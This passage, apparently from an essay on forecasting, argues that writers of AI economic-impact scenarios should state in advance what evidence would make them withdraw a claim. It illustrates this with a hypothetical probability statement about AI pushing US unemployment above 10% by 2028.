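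Few scenarios are published alongside that many independent ones, so the writers should also say what early evidence would make them withdraw the claim. Citrini Research could have written, "We think there is at least a 5% chance that AI will push American unemployment above 10% by June 2028. We will withdraw that figure if employment in the occupations most exposed to AI hasn't fallen by the middle of 2027." The writers would have to list those occupations beforehand and say how large a fall would count. A critic could then argue in 2026 that 5% is too high, or check in mid-2027 whether employment had fallen enough.
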